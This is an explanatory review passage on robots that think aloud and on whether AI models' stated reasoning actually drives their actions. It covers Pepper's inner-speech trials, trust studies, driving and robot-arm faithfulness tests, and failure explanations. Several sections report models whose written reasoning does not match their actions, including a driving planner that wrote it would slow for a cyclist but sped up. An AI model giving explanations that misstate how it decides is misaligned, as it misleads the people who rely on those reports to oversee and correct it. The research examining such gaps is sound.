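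In another trial, the user said "Pick the fork" when the fork was already on the table. With inner speech, Pepper remarked on this, asked itself whether its knowledge was wrong, and then asked the user, "What do you really want?" The user asked for a glass instead, and the trial counted as a success after 58 seconds. Without inner speech, Pepper stopped after 5 seconds and explained why it could not do this, and the trial counted as a failure.

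### The results

Pipitone and Chella ran 60 trials with a single participant, 30 with inner speech and 30 without. Pepper and the participant faced each other across the table, and the researchers glued plastic cutlery to sponges so that the robot could grip it. They built a conflict into 20 of the 30 trials in each set. The participant might ask Pepper to put an item where the etiquette didn't allow it, or ask for an item that was already on the table, or part of the robot might not be working. Pepper didn't use its cameras, so the researchers entered the table's layout and the robot's state before each trial.

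| | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials that the participant judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time to start the action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Average time spent on a conflict | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

Inner speech added an average of 55 seconds to each request. Over 30 requests, that came to more than 27 minutes. Pepper completed eight more trials with inner speech, so the added time was nearly three and a half minutes for each extra completed trial. Pipitone and Chella call the delay a weak point but say it is not downtime, because the partner is listening to the robot or answering it, though a partner with other things to do might disagree.

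### Was it the speech or the question?

The eight extra trials may not be due to thinking aloud, because the version of Pepper with inner speech could also ask the user what to do and act on the answer, while the other version could not. A robot that had no self-talk but could ask "That breaks the etiquette, shall I do it anyway?" might have completed the same trials in a few seconds. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test a robot like that, and preferably also one that reasons aloud but never asks anything.

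The scoring favoured the talking version too. Pipitone and Chella defined success as starting the requested action without breaking a rule. They counted the napkin trial as a success even though Pepper broke the rule, because the user had confirmed the request. The other version failed if it put the napkin in the same place. This is defensible, since a robot that checks before it breaks a rule has behaved better than one that doesn't check. But the score partly measures whether the robot got permission, which it could do by asking a question without thinking aloud. In the fork trial, Pepper succeeded without doing what the user first asked.

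Success also meant only that the robot had started the right movement. If the gripper then dropped the napkin, the trial still counted.

The size of the gap also depends on the mix of requests. Only 10 trials in each set had no conflict, so the version without inner speech, which completed 18 in total, must have completed at least 8 of its 20 conflict trials. If every request had been like "Give me the napkin", there would probably have been no gap. Two-thirds of the requests in the trials involved a conflict, which is likely a higher share than most households would see.

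The transparency result is weaker still, because it rests on one person's yes-or-no answers. After each trial, the participant reported whether the robot's decisions could be traced and reproduced, a requirement that Pipitone and Chella took from a UNESCO report on robot ethics. They didn't test whether the participant could predict what Pepper would do next. In the fork trial without inner speech, Pepper gave its reason for stopping, but the participant still judged it not transparent. The answers may therefore have depended partly on whether the exchange ended well.

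Finally, all of Pepper's sentences came from knowledge that its designers had fixed in advance. Pipitone and Chella list this as a limitation of the study and state that the robot did not learn or discover anything new. However, *Channeling the Inner Voice of Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, said that Pepper "learned how to perform tasks better" through self-dialogue, with the help of a continual "dress rehearsal". Pepper completed more trials with inner speech than without it, but it did not improve with practice.

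### Trust in a robot that talks to itself

The Palermo researchers also expected inner speech to affect trust. In *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) argued that it could do so by making a robot more transparent and more like a person.

In the first test, reported in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), 27 volunteers used a tablet to set a virtual table with Pepper for about 15 minutes. They filled in the same questionnaires before and after the session, 15 days apart. Their average trust in the robot rose from 65.7 to 68.9 out of 100. However, the pandemic had delayed recruiting a control group, and the researchers acknowledged that the increase might have come simply from meeting the robot.

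The full study, *Robot’s Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, compared 33 people who heard Pepper's inner speech with a control group of 18 who did not. The groups were uneven because many people in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire.

This comparison was fairer than the one in the lunch-table experiment, because Pepper spoke to the participants in both groups and only the self-talk differed. If a participant called Bill asked for the knife on the wrong side of the plate, Pepper would ask, "Bill, do you really want to infringe the etiquette rule for the knife?" Under the study's protocol, both groups heard such questions, but only the inner-speech group also heard Pepper speculate that Bill was testing it, or say, "I don't want to disappoint him."

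Trust rose by 8.9 points in the group that heard the self-talk and by 8.6 points in the group that did not. If self-talk had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 94 times in 100. Meeting Pepper seems to have raised people's trust, and hearing the self-talk added nothing measurable.

The researchers suggest two reasons why they found no effect of inner speech on trust. None of the participants had met a robot before, so the novelty may have hidden any smaller effect, and the task carried no risk, since a mistake only meant a misplaced knife on a tablet. Both reasons are plausible, and a study of experienced users doing a riskier job could still find an effect. But the result still undercuts the preliminary study, because trust rose just as much without the inner speech.

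Inner speech made Pepper seem more alive and more intelligent. On a five-point scale, the average rating for how alive it seemed rose from 3.20 to 3.76 with inner speech, and from 3.46 to 3.51 without it. The average rating for intelligence rose from 3.89 to 4.18 with inner speech, and fell from 4.16 to 4.02 without it. The control group started higher on both scales, so the final gaps were only 0.25 and 0.16 of a point.

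It is also unclear how much of this came from hearing the robot reason. Pepper addressed the participants formally but talked to itself informally, often making ironic or sarcastic comments about them. A robot that remarks, "But I'm robot, the knife never hurts me," will probably seem livelier whether or not it explains anything. The researchers also scripted every line, so the version that people found more intelligent was no more capable than the other.

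### Remarks from a robot that is learning

*Unveiling the Learning Curve*, by Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues, used a simpler form of inner speech, short remarks about how a robot's learning was going. Over a video link, 108 people watched a Furhat robot, a talking head with a projected face, learn to move two cubes between three pillars into an arrangement the viewer had chosen. A third of the viewers heard the robot's remarks, a third saw it make facial expressions, and a third got a mixture, with expressions for small changes and remarks for bigger ones. The viewers pressed a stop button when they thought the robot had learned the best route.

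Viewers who heard remarks pressed the button sooner than those who saw only expressions, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Angelopoulos and colleagues took this to mean that inner speech was more transparent. But pressing sooner is only better if the robot has finished learning, and the groups did not differ in how close their presses were to the moment it finished. No group watched a robot with neither remarks nor expressions, so the study can't show whether remarks were better than silence. Viewers found remarks combined with expressions warmer than remarks alone, but the combination was no more transparent.

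The remarks did at least report something real. The robot chose them according to a quantity that its learning program calculates after every move, the temporal difference error:

error = reward + (discount × value of the new position) − value of the old position

The "value" of a position is the program's estimate of future rewards, and the discount makes later rewards count for less. If a move turns out better than the program predicted, the error is positive, and the robot says something like "I am getting better" or "Excellent". If it turns out worse, the robot might say, "This is not good."

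This number measures surprise, not skill. Once the robot has learned the task, its predictions are accurate and the error is close to zero. Yet the remarks assigned to an error of zero were "Not bad" and "I am learning in baby steps." Anyone who took those words literally would think the robot still had much to learn.

### A nursing home and an operating theatre

The Palermo group has since moved to settings where mistakes would matter more, though so far only in simulation. In *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot's self-talk can make people more considerate. Participants played a game in which they set a place at a nursing-home lunch for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while the robot set places for other diners. One group worked with a robot that thought aloud and the other with a conventional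 one.

*The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, the group's own summary, reports from questionnaires that people who heard the inner speech were more aware of the resident's needs and felt more empathy. The researchers call the results preliminary. They also leave open what caused the effect, since a robot that talks through its choices gives people more to consider than one that doesn't, and a printed note about the resident's needs might work as well.

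Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2026), in *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, used Pepper to teach people how to lay out instruments for an operation on blood vessels. When a learner touches the suture scissors on a tablet, the program looks up facts about the scissors and combines them in a sentence. Pepper says that the scissors cut sutures, that surgeons use them in the middle phase of the operation, and that they belong at the fourth point in the second row. It then hears "cut" and "suture" in its own sentence and continues, "To cut a suture means that the patient has stitches." The next fact is that stitches are for sewing wounds.

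The example shows how easily the loop drifts off topic. In the first sentence, Pepper tells the learner where to put the scissors. By the third, it is explaining stitches, which a theatre nurse hardly needs. The program keeps going until it runs out of linked facts, whether or not they are relevant to the decision.

Only two people took part, a vascular surgeon and someone with no medical background. Each had one lesson with inner speech and one without, on different operations. The researchers report that inner speech reassured the participants and made them feel they had learned more, but they don't claim statistical support for this. The self-talk also contained facts the participants were supposed to learn, so the lesson with inner speech may have taught them more.

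### Inner speech from a language model

Language models remove the need to write every sentence or rule in advance. In *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2025) built a version of Pepper that gives advice on meals. The language model LLaMA 3 generates both the robot's inner speech and what it says to the user. The inner speech consists of notes on whether a request contains everything the robot needs. If someone asks it to register a new user but gives only a name, the notes list what is missing and the robot asks for it. If the request is complete, the robot queries a database of dishes, allergens and users.

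The robot produced the notes in about one second, but it also had to work out what the user wanted, so it took about 3.6 seconds to start saying them. A question about a dish took 5.6 seconds in all and a meal plan about 14 seconds, or more than 20 if the robot had to ask for missing details twice. Belcamino and colleagues consider this acceptable for single questions but too slow for natural conversation.

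To check whether people could follow Pepper's inner speech, the researchers gave 14 participants written samples of it, without the user's request or the robot's reply. The participants had to say what the robot was trying to do, what information it needed, and whether the user had supplied it. They scored an average of 2.81 out of 3. The lowest score, 2.00, was for a sample in which the user changed the subject halfway through. The written samples were easy to understand, but no participant heard a robot speak them, and there was no comparison with a robot that didn't speak its reasoning aloud. The researchers left the effect on trust for a later study.

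A language model can also sound as if it is thinking aloud while revealing little of its reasoning. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a speech system, not a robot, that turns a model's written reasoning into short remarks for the user. Under the system's instructions, each remark must be one sentence of at most ten words, sound like a "partially formed spoken thought", and mention only the reasoning up to that point. But the instructions also include the finished answer, which the remark must not contradict. If the model had begun with a mistaken line of reasoning and then corrected itself, the listener would hear little sign of it.

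JANUS, the newest design from the Pepper researchers and their colleagues in Genoa, instead separates inner speech from what the user hears (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction*). Its inner speech is a control step that ends in one of four decisions: proceed, ask for clarification, switch to another subject, or reject the request. The robot doesn't have to say any of this aloud, and a different module writes its replies.

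Their reason for the split is that if a model decides and explains in the same step, the explanation may be a fluent justification that doesn't match what the system actually looked up or checked. JANUS therefore aims to meet a condition on every answer:

claims in the answer ⊆ claims the evidence supports ∪ safe statements

Everything the robot asserts must either follow from its memory and database results or be a statement that needs no evidence, such as an admission that it is unsure. If a user asks how many carbohydrates there are in tiramisu, the inner speech module checks that the request names a dish and decides to proceed. Another module looks up the figure, and the reply has to use it. Belcamino and colleagues tested the modules one at a time against prepared answers and report high agreement, but these tests don't show how people would respond to the whole system.

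JANUS keeps the part of the lunch-table experiment that probably contributed most to its results. A robot built this way could notice that the napkin doesn't belong on the fork, ask the user about it in one sentence, and leave out the rest of the monologue.

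## Does the stated reasoning cause the action?

Pepper's program needs each sentence to trigger its next rule, so the robot's words affect what it does. A vision-language-action model writes its reasoning before it moves, but even sensible-sounding reasoning may not affect the movement, because the model still has the camera image and the instruction and may use only those.

The way developers train these models makes it likely that the stated reasoning does not cause the action. *ARC* (2026) points out that a network can learn to write the reasoning well while still predicting its movements from vision alone.

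As with embodied chain of thought, the reasons in the training data are usually written after the fact. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 explain the path a human driver went on to take. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini the car's future path drawn on the camera image, but told it not to mention the path when it justified the manoeuvre.

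### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. Training a driving model to write about pedestrians might improve its steering by teaching it to detect them, even if it doesn't use the text to pick a path. Its reasoning would then be functional but not faithful. If a robot wrongly writes "the cup is on the left" and therefore reaches left, over an empty table, its reasoning is faithful but not functional.

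A model that reasons before acting can be written as two steps:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here o is what the robot observes, z is the text and a is the action. The model first writes the text based on the observation, then chooses the action based on both. Because of the last o in the formula, the model can choose the action from the observation alone and ignore the text.

To close it, Foutter and colleagues divide the text into a scene description (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "lane keeping" (z₃). In a strictly faithful model, each step depends only on the one before:

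π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Suppose a car is on a straight road and its driving model has written that it will keep its lane. An engineer replaces that decision with "turn right" without changing the image. If the text produces the action, the planned path must turn right. If the path still runs straight, it came from something other than the text. Foutter and colleagues use this test to define what they call mechanistic faithfulness, but consider it impractical to train a model on it directly.

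The definition is too strict if taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the corner is or where the kerb runs, so any usable car has to use the image of the road again before it steers. A more reasonable definition would require the text to determine whether the car turns but let the image determine how.

### What happens when researchers change the text

Several teams have run tests like this one, with conflicting results.

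Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested a model from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that picks a direction for the car, and found that the reasoning text controlled its decisions. They measured its choices by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. The model scored 72.14 with its own reasoning and 11.84 when they replaced that reasoning with an unrelated text. When they kept the model's description of the scene and changed only the directions in it, the model scored 16.80.

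By contrast, Song and colleagues found that their model's stated decision had almost no effect on its driving. When they replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, its driving score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. The camera hardly mattered either, as a version trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92. But a version trained without the car's speed, recent positions and route scored only 54.56. The model seems to have learned to continue whatever the car was already doing.

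The researchers then mirrored the car's recorded history but not the images, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the text gave a correct argument for one direction, but the planned path went in the other.

The two models had different inputs and training, but part of the conflict may come from what each team measured. Lin and colleagues also had their model plan paths. The unrelated text raised the average path error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and the altered directions raised it only to 1.88. The text apparently had a strong effect on decisions that the model expresses in a word or two but a weak effect on the coordinates of a path, which is worrying because a car follows the coordinates.

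The best evidence that a robot arm's written reasoning affects its actions comes from Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and gave a robot wrong instructions, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". Its success rate fell from 97.3 to 11.5 per cent. They then kept the wrong instructions but supplied the reasoning the robot's model would have written for the right ones. The success rate rose to 59.3 per cent, with gains on all ten tasks.

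Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would restore success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short. They had also chosen tasks in which the text should matter most. All ten took place in the same scene, so the robot couldn't work out its goal by looking. A robot has less need to read its own reasoning when the scene suggests the goal, as when it finds one dirty cup beside an open dishwasher.

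Language models that act only through text can also depend heavily on what they have written. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in 396 pairs. On average, the models gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the one that matched the prompt. Training can reduce this dependence. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong reason into 400 choices in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The original model followed it 81.75 per cent of the time and the retrained model 28.25 per cent. The retrained model still made some use of its own reasoning, because its accuracy fell from 86.50 to 80.75 per cent when it had to choose without writing any. This shows a weakness in the overwriting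 test, since a model that notices and rejects a planted mistake will look unfaithful even if it uses its own reasoning.

### When the driving improves and the reasoning doesn't

Another approach is to improve a model's driving and see whether its reasoning improves too. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model saved before and after a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For each of 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately checked which version's path was closer to the correct one.

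The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was no better or worse. Its sideways error fell most reliably where its reasoning had also improved, which suggests some connection. But the error also fell when neither version's explanation fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, and their design couldn't have settled the question. Some of their six categories contain few of the 200 samples, and the study didn't test whether changing the text would change the path. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the fine control of steering, which an explanation wouldn't need to include. Still, the comparison shows that a better path is not evidence of better reasoning.

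### Pinocchio, a critic for consistency

Because rewarding good paths doesn't reliably improve the reasoning, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to reward the reasoning itself. The critic, Pinocchio, is a small vision-language model that checks five links:

- the camera image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
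- the justification and the path

An explanation counts as consistent only if all five links hold. If R is 1 for a link that holds and 0 for one that doesn't, the score is the product:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

Gemini labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from. On a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent against Gemini's labels on new examples.

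The researchers used American driving data to train several planners from the same starting model, each with a different reward. They tested the planners on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| What the training rewarded | Average path error | All five links hold | Path fits the stated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% |
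| Reasoning that agrees with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% |

The paper's headline faithfulness gains of 4 and 18 per cent are the percentage-point gaps between Pinocchio's score of 61.4 and the scores in the two rows above it. On American roads, the smaller gap shrank to 2.4 points. Gemini also graded the final test, so the planner trained with Pinocchio had in effect been trained to satisfy its grader. That planner followed its own written reasoning better than the planner that learned from reference reasoning, but described the scene less accurately.

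Foutter and colleagues also tested rare situations, using Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They counted how often a planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason. Both planners failed in more than nine scenes out of ten. Pinocchio's planner succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five) and a version of Alpamayo in 4.6 per cent (about three). With so few scenes, this 1.6-fold improvement could easily be due to chance.

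Perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the reasoning produced the action, because a model could write a perfectly consistent account while computing its path from the image without using that account. Foutter and colleagues prove, however, that perfect consistency is necessary for strict faithfulness, assuming an infallible judge. In a strictly faithful model, each step comes only from the one before, so whatever matters in a later step must trace back to an earlier one. Every R is therefore 1, and so is their product.

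The remark about full hands would be such an account if it came from the kitchen robot that learned by copying people.

The first half of the proof also depends on what "consistent" means. If a car generates "so I will go" because it generated "the light is red", and then goes because of those words, it is acting on its stated reasons. The second step comes from the first, which is all the proof requires. But Gemini and Pinocchio would presumably mark the link as inconsistent, because the reasoning is absurd. In practice the critic measures whether the reasons make sense as well as whether the steps belong together, so it could mark down a model that reasons badly but acts on its stated reasons.

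### Stopping the model early

If a robot settles on its movement before it has finished reasoning, cutting the reasoning short shouldn't change the movement. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, turned this idea into a measurement. They let the model write the first i steps of its reasoning, forced it to output a movement Aᵢ, and compared this with the movement A that it chose after writing everything:

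AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The right-hand side adds up the differences between the two movements. A large total suggests that the missing steps mattered, and a total near zero suggests that the robot had already made its choice.

Duan and colleagues built a faster version of embodied chain of thought and wanted to check that its reasoning was as faithful as the original's. The fast version reuses text from the previous step, because much of it barely changes. The plan, for instance, changed by an average of 8.4 per cent between steps. An even faster version, which they call asynchronous, lets the robot move without waiting for the new text to finish.

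| Version (in simulation) | Time per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 seconds | 70.3% |
| Fast | 2.2 seconds | 80.0% |
| Asynchronous | 0.7 seconds | 77.5% |

The paper presents the faithfulness results only as curves, from 1,000 steps of LIBERO tasks. The fast version stayed close to the original for most reasoning steps, while the asynchronous version was generally less faithful. Yet the asynchronous version completed more tasks than the original, both in simulation and on a real arm (70 against 64 per cent). The weaker link between words and movement therefore did no harm that success rates would measure.

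The difference was also small when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, so it could often get close to its final movement without any. Duan and colleagues think this is because they started from a model that had learned to act without text. Even a large difference would not prove that the reasoning causes the movement, because a half-finished text may confuse a model used to complete ones.

### Checking the words against the outcome

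Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, define faithfulness more practically, as whether the robot's movements achieve what its text plan describes. They found that on familiar tasks their robot's plans were always right and most failures came from its movements. For example, a robot might write that it needs to pick up the soup, but grasp the cream cheese instead.

Their system checks for this before the robot moves. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it proposes ten sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each one would end, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

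With this check, the robot completed 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks. On new combinations of tasks it had learned, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 per cent. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, it completed 45 per cent, over 17 points more than the next best method. Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds.

All of these tests took place in simulation, where the system could predict an outcome by running a copy of the same simulated world. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of how objects behave, and that model could be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes when one object hides another, and the check can't help if none of the ten sequences would work.

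The check makes the robot's words affect its action, since a different plan would select a different movement. But it covers only what the robot intends to do. If the robot wrote "I will pick up the soup because the butter is too slippery", the system would confirm that it had picked up the soup but would not test the claim about the butter.

### Does the reasoning mainly help during training?

Reasoning text could improve a robot's performance without influencing its individual movements, if learning to write it teaches the network what to notice. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested this by leaving the reasoning out of some training examples, so that the finished robot could work with or without it. On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, this robot succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time without writing any reasoning, compared with 90.8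 per cent for a standard reasoning model.

Another model learned to write reasons in one stage of training and to move in a later one. It never wrote reasons while acting, but it still beat a model trained without them by 5.4 points. Replacing the reasons with meaningless filler lowered success by 3.8 points, so the benefit didn't come from the extra computation that longer text allows.

On a more varied set of tasks with a real arm, writing the reasons did help. Without them, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the LIBERO tasks are repetitive enough for a model to memorise the reasoning. But the robot was about three times as fast without the text, which gives developers a strong motive to leave it out. The training method in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also includes this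 kind of dropout.

Lin and colleagues had their model choose an action first and explain it afterwards. This worked better than reasoning first, both for the car's directions (an F1 of 74.50 against 72.14) and for a simulated robot arm (69.2 against 67.1 per cent of tasks completed). It also beat models trained without any explanations, which scored an F1 of 73.49 and completed 62.0 per cent of tasks. Since the explanation came too late to influence the action, its benefit must have come from training.

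The gaps in driving scores are small, and the data are private to Li Auto. A weaker driving model did gain from reasoning first, and better-written reasoning raised the stronger model's score to 73.85. Still, a developer who looked only at these scores would have the model explain last. The model would then write every explanation after choosing the action, and the explanation would probably sound convincing because the chosen action is part of the model's input.

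Some developers are trying to tie the text more closely to the movement. The training text in ARC describes the current situation, its cause, the effect that the next movements should have, and what to avoid. After this training, the part of the network that generates movements gave much more of its attention to the text. This is encouraging, but attention to the text does not show how closely the movements follow it.

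### Reasoning without words

Some of the newest robot models do part or all of their reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network passes between its stages. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) still writes out a prediction of how the scene will change and a plan for what to do. It then compresses this into a single list of numbers, and the later stages receive it only in that form. A person can read the text but can't tell which parts of it the list preserves.

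Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, replace reasoning in text with a set of "continuous thoughts". Their model generates its movements from these thoughts and never turns them into words. They argue that a sentence about completing a subtask covers many movements and gives little guidance on the next one, and that language conveys exact positions poorly.

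During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movements from the same numbers, which is meant to make the thoughts usable by more than the network that produced them. On simulated tasks with altered objects, positions and goals, the model's average success rate was 64.0 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for π0.5, an established robot model. On two real robots, success on subtasks improved by 40.4 and 26.3 per cent. But the thoughts are tested for usefulness only on another copy of the network, and a person standing beside the robot would have nothing to listen to.

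Other researchers are trying to translate hidden states back into language. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) does this for ordinary language models by inserting a hidden state into a prompt and having a model describe it. For robots, *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang et al., 2026) is designed around "verbalizable latent planning", in which a language model learns to put the robot's compressed plans into words.

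A translation like this may also be fluent but wrong, so it needs the same kind of test. An engineer could alter the hidden state until the arm reaches for the plate instead of the cup, then check whether the translation changes from "cup" to "plate". If it still mentions the cup, it isn't describing whatever guides the arm.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

People misreport their reasons too, though they still rely on each other's explanations every day. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often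 explain themselves by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would.

Defenders of written reasoning can make the same argument for robots. Even if a trace isn't quite how the robot decided, people might still be able to use it to predict what the robot will do next, or to notice that it has misunderstood something.

The German driving scenes give some idea of how well the text predicts behaviour. In the starting model, the path fitted the stated decision 60.1 per cent of the time, so a passenger who relied on the decision would have been misled in about two cases out of five. With Pinocchio's training, this fell to between one in five and one in six. Easy cases may account for much of even the better result, since cars mostly stay in their lane. Foutter and colleagues don't report how often a passenger would be right by always expecting the car to do so.

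The text was much less useful in the scenes with painted hazards, where a passenger would most need it. The path from Pinocchio's planner responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of these scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2 per cent. In at least nine of the 66 scenes, the path therefore responded to a hazard that the explanation didn't properly address. The opposite error, in which the explanation addresses the hazard but the path doesn't, is more dangerous. For example, when faced with a cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

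The argument is stronger when it comes to exposing mistakes, at least where the robot follows its text. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which people gave feedback on a robot's reasoning once per attempt. With the corrected text, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent. The reasoning had to contain the mistake and have enough influence that correcting it changed the movement, but it didn't have to be a complete account of how the robot decided. The CW-Net display helped engineers for a similar reason, since that planner could choose a path only through the values on the screen.

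Correcting the text would not have helped the car whose history Song and colleagues mirrored, since the text was already right and the path was wrong. A program that compared the two could still have raised an alarm. The text reflected the camera image, while the path followed the car's recorded motion. The text was therefore useful as a separate description of the road, though not as an explanation of the steering. But the car needs a program that makes this comparison, because a passenger who hears only the correct sentence has no reason to intervene.

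## Does an explanation help when a robot fails or refuses a request?

When a robot stops in the middle of a job, the person next to it has to decide whether to wait, help, ask for something else or give up. They often can't tell which to do just by looking at the robot. An arm that has stopped above a bin of screws may start again by itself in a few seconds, or it may stay there until somebody moves the bin.

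*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a worker who keeps a robot supplied with screws. If a screw is too far away for the robot to pick up, the worker should push the container closer. If the robot can't see the screw, the worker should clear whatever is blocking its camera. A worker who hears only "I could not pick up the screw" has to guess which problem occurred, and a wrong guess leads to another failure.

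Researchers can judge an explanation by whether the person who hears it does the right thing. But that requires a working robot and a problem that somebody has to fix, so most experiments use easier measures, such as what people think went wrong or which explanation they like best. These measures don't always favor the same explanation.

### Warnings from assumption checkers

LeMasurier and colleagues used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which ran on a behaviour tree. An ordinary tree shows that an action has failed but not always why. The researchers therefore added assumption checkers, small monitors that test whether the conditions an action depends on still hold. To grasp a screw, the robot needs the screw to be where the camera last located it. If somebody moves the bin, a checker detects this, and the robot can report the problem before it reaches for the screw. The researchers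 added the checkers by hand, so the robot could warn people only about assumptions the researchers had thought of.

In one study, 186 people each watched three videos in which a robot failed to fetch a screw and put it in a parts tray. The bin was empty in one video, the experimenter moved the bin in another, and the tray was out of reach in the third. Each viewer heard a different type of message in each video, then chose the cause of the failure from a list and rated the robot from 1 to 7.

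| | No explanation | Explanation after the failure | Warning from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | "I could not complete my task." | I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]. | [Broken assumption], so I will not be able to [subgoal]. |
| Chose the right cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Chose the right cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Chose the right cause: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
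| Average trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Average perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |

The warnings did best on every measure, and 127 of the 186 viewers preferred them. Compared with no explanation, explanations after the failure made viewers trust the robot more and feel more confident about what had gone wrong. But they hardly helped viewers choose the right cause when the bin had moved or the tray was out of reach.

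When the bin was empty, these explanations misled people. The template produced sentences such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." About 52 per cent of viewers in this group concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5 per cent of those who heard no explanation. A worker who believed this would check the camera instead of fetching more screws.

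It is harder to say why the warnings worked, because they came earlier than the other messages and also gave the actual cause instead of the step that had failed. LeMasurier and colleagues didn't test a robot that said "The bin is empty" only after it had failed, and such a robot might have done as well. Viewers' ratings of the timing don't settle this either, because viewers rated the timing of the explanations after the failure as more appropriate than that of the bare message, although the robot gave both at the same point.

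Every video also showed a real problem, whereas checkers in a factory would sometimes raise false alarms. A worker who had twice gone to refill a full bin would probably pay less attention to the third warning.

### Which details point to the cause

The warnings suggest that people need to hear the cause. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested this more directly by varying the content of the explanation while keeping the timing the same. The explanations were for a robot that can identify what has gone wrong but not how a person could fix it.

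In one study, 70 people watched simulations of a robot moving groceries from a dining table to a kitchen counter. One group got no explanation. Another learned only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and another also learned the context ("because the object is hidden from view"). Two more groups got these explanations and some history, namely that the robot had finished scanning the objects in front of it. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, so that the researchers could measure how much each person improved on the next twelve.

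People were better at naming the cause of a failure when the explanation included context than when it gave only the failed action or when there was no explanation. The evidence that context helped them choose a remedy was weaker, since it had a clear advantage only over no explanation. Explanations that included history also did better than no explanation, but the paper doesn't report a clear advantage over explanations that left it out. Including both context and history was most useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the pictures.

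With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Das and colleagues also left out ten people who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, so the results apply to people who need an explanation and may not apply to those who can see the problem for themselves, such as milk that is behind the cereal.

### Templates or generated sentences?

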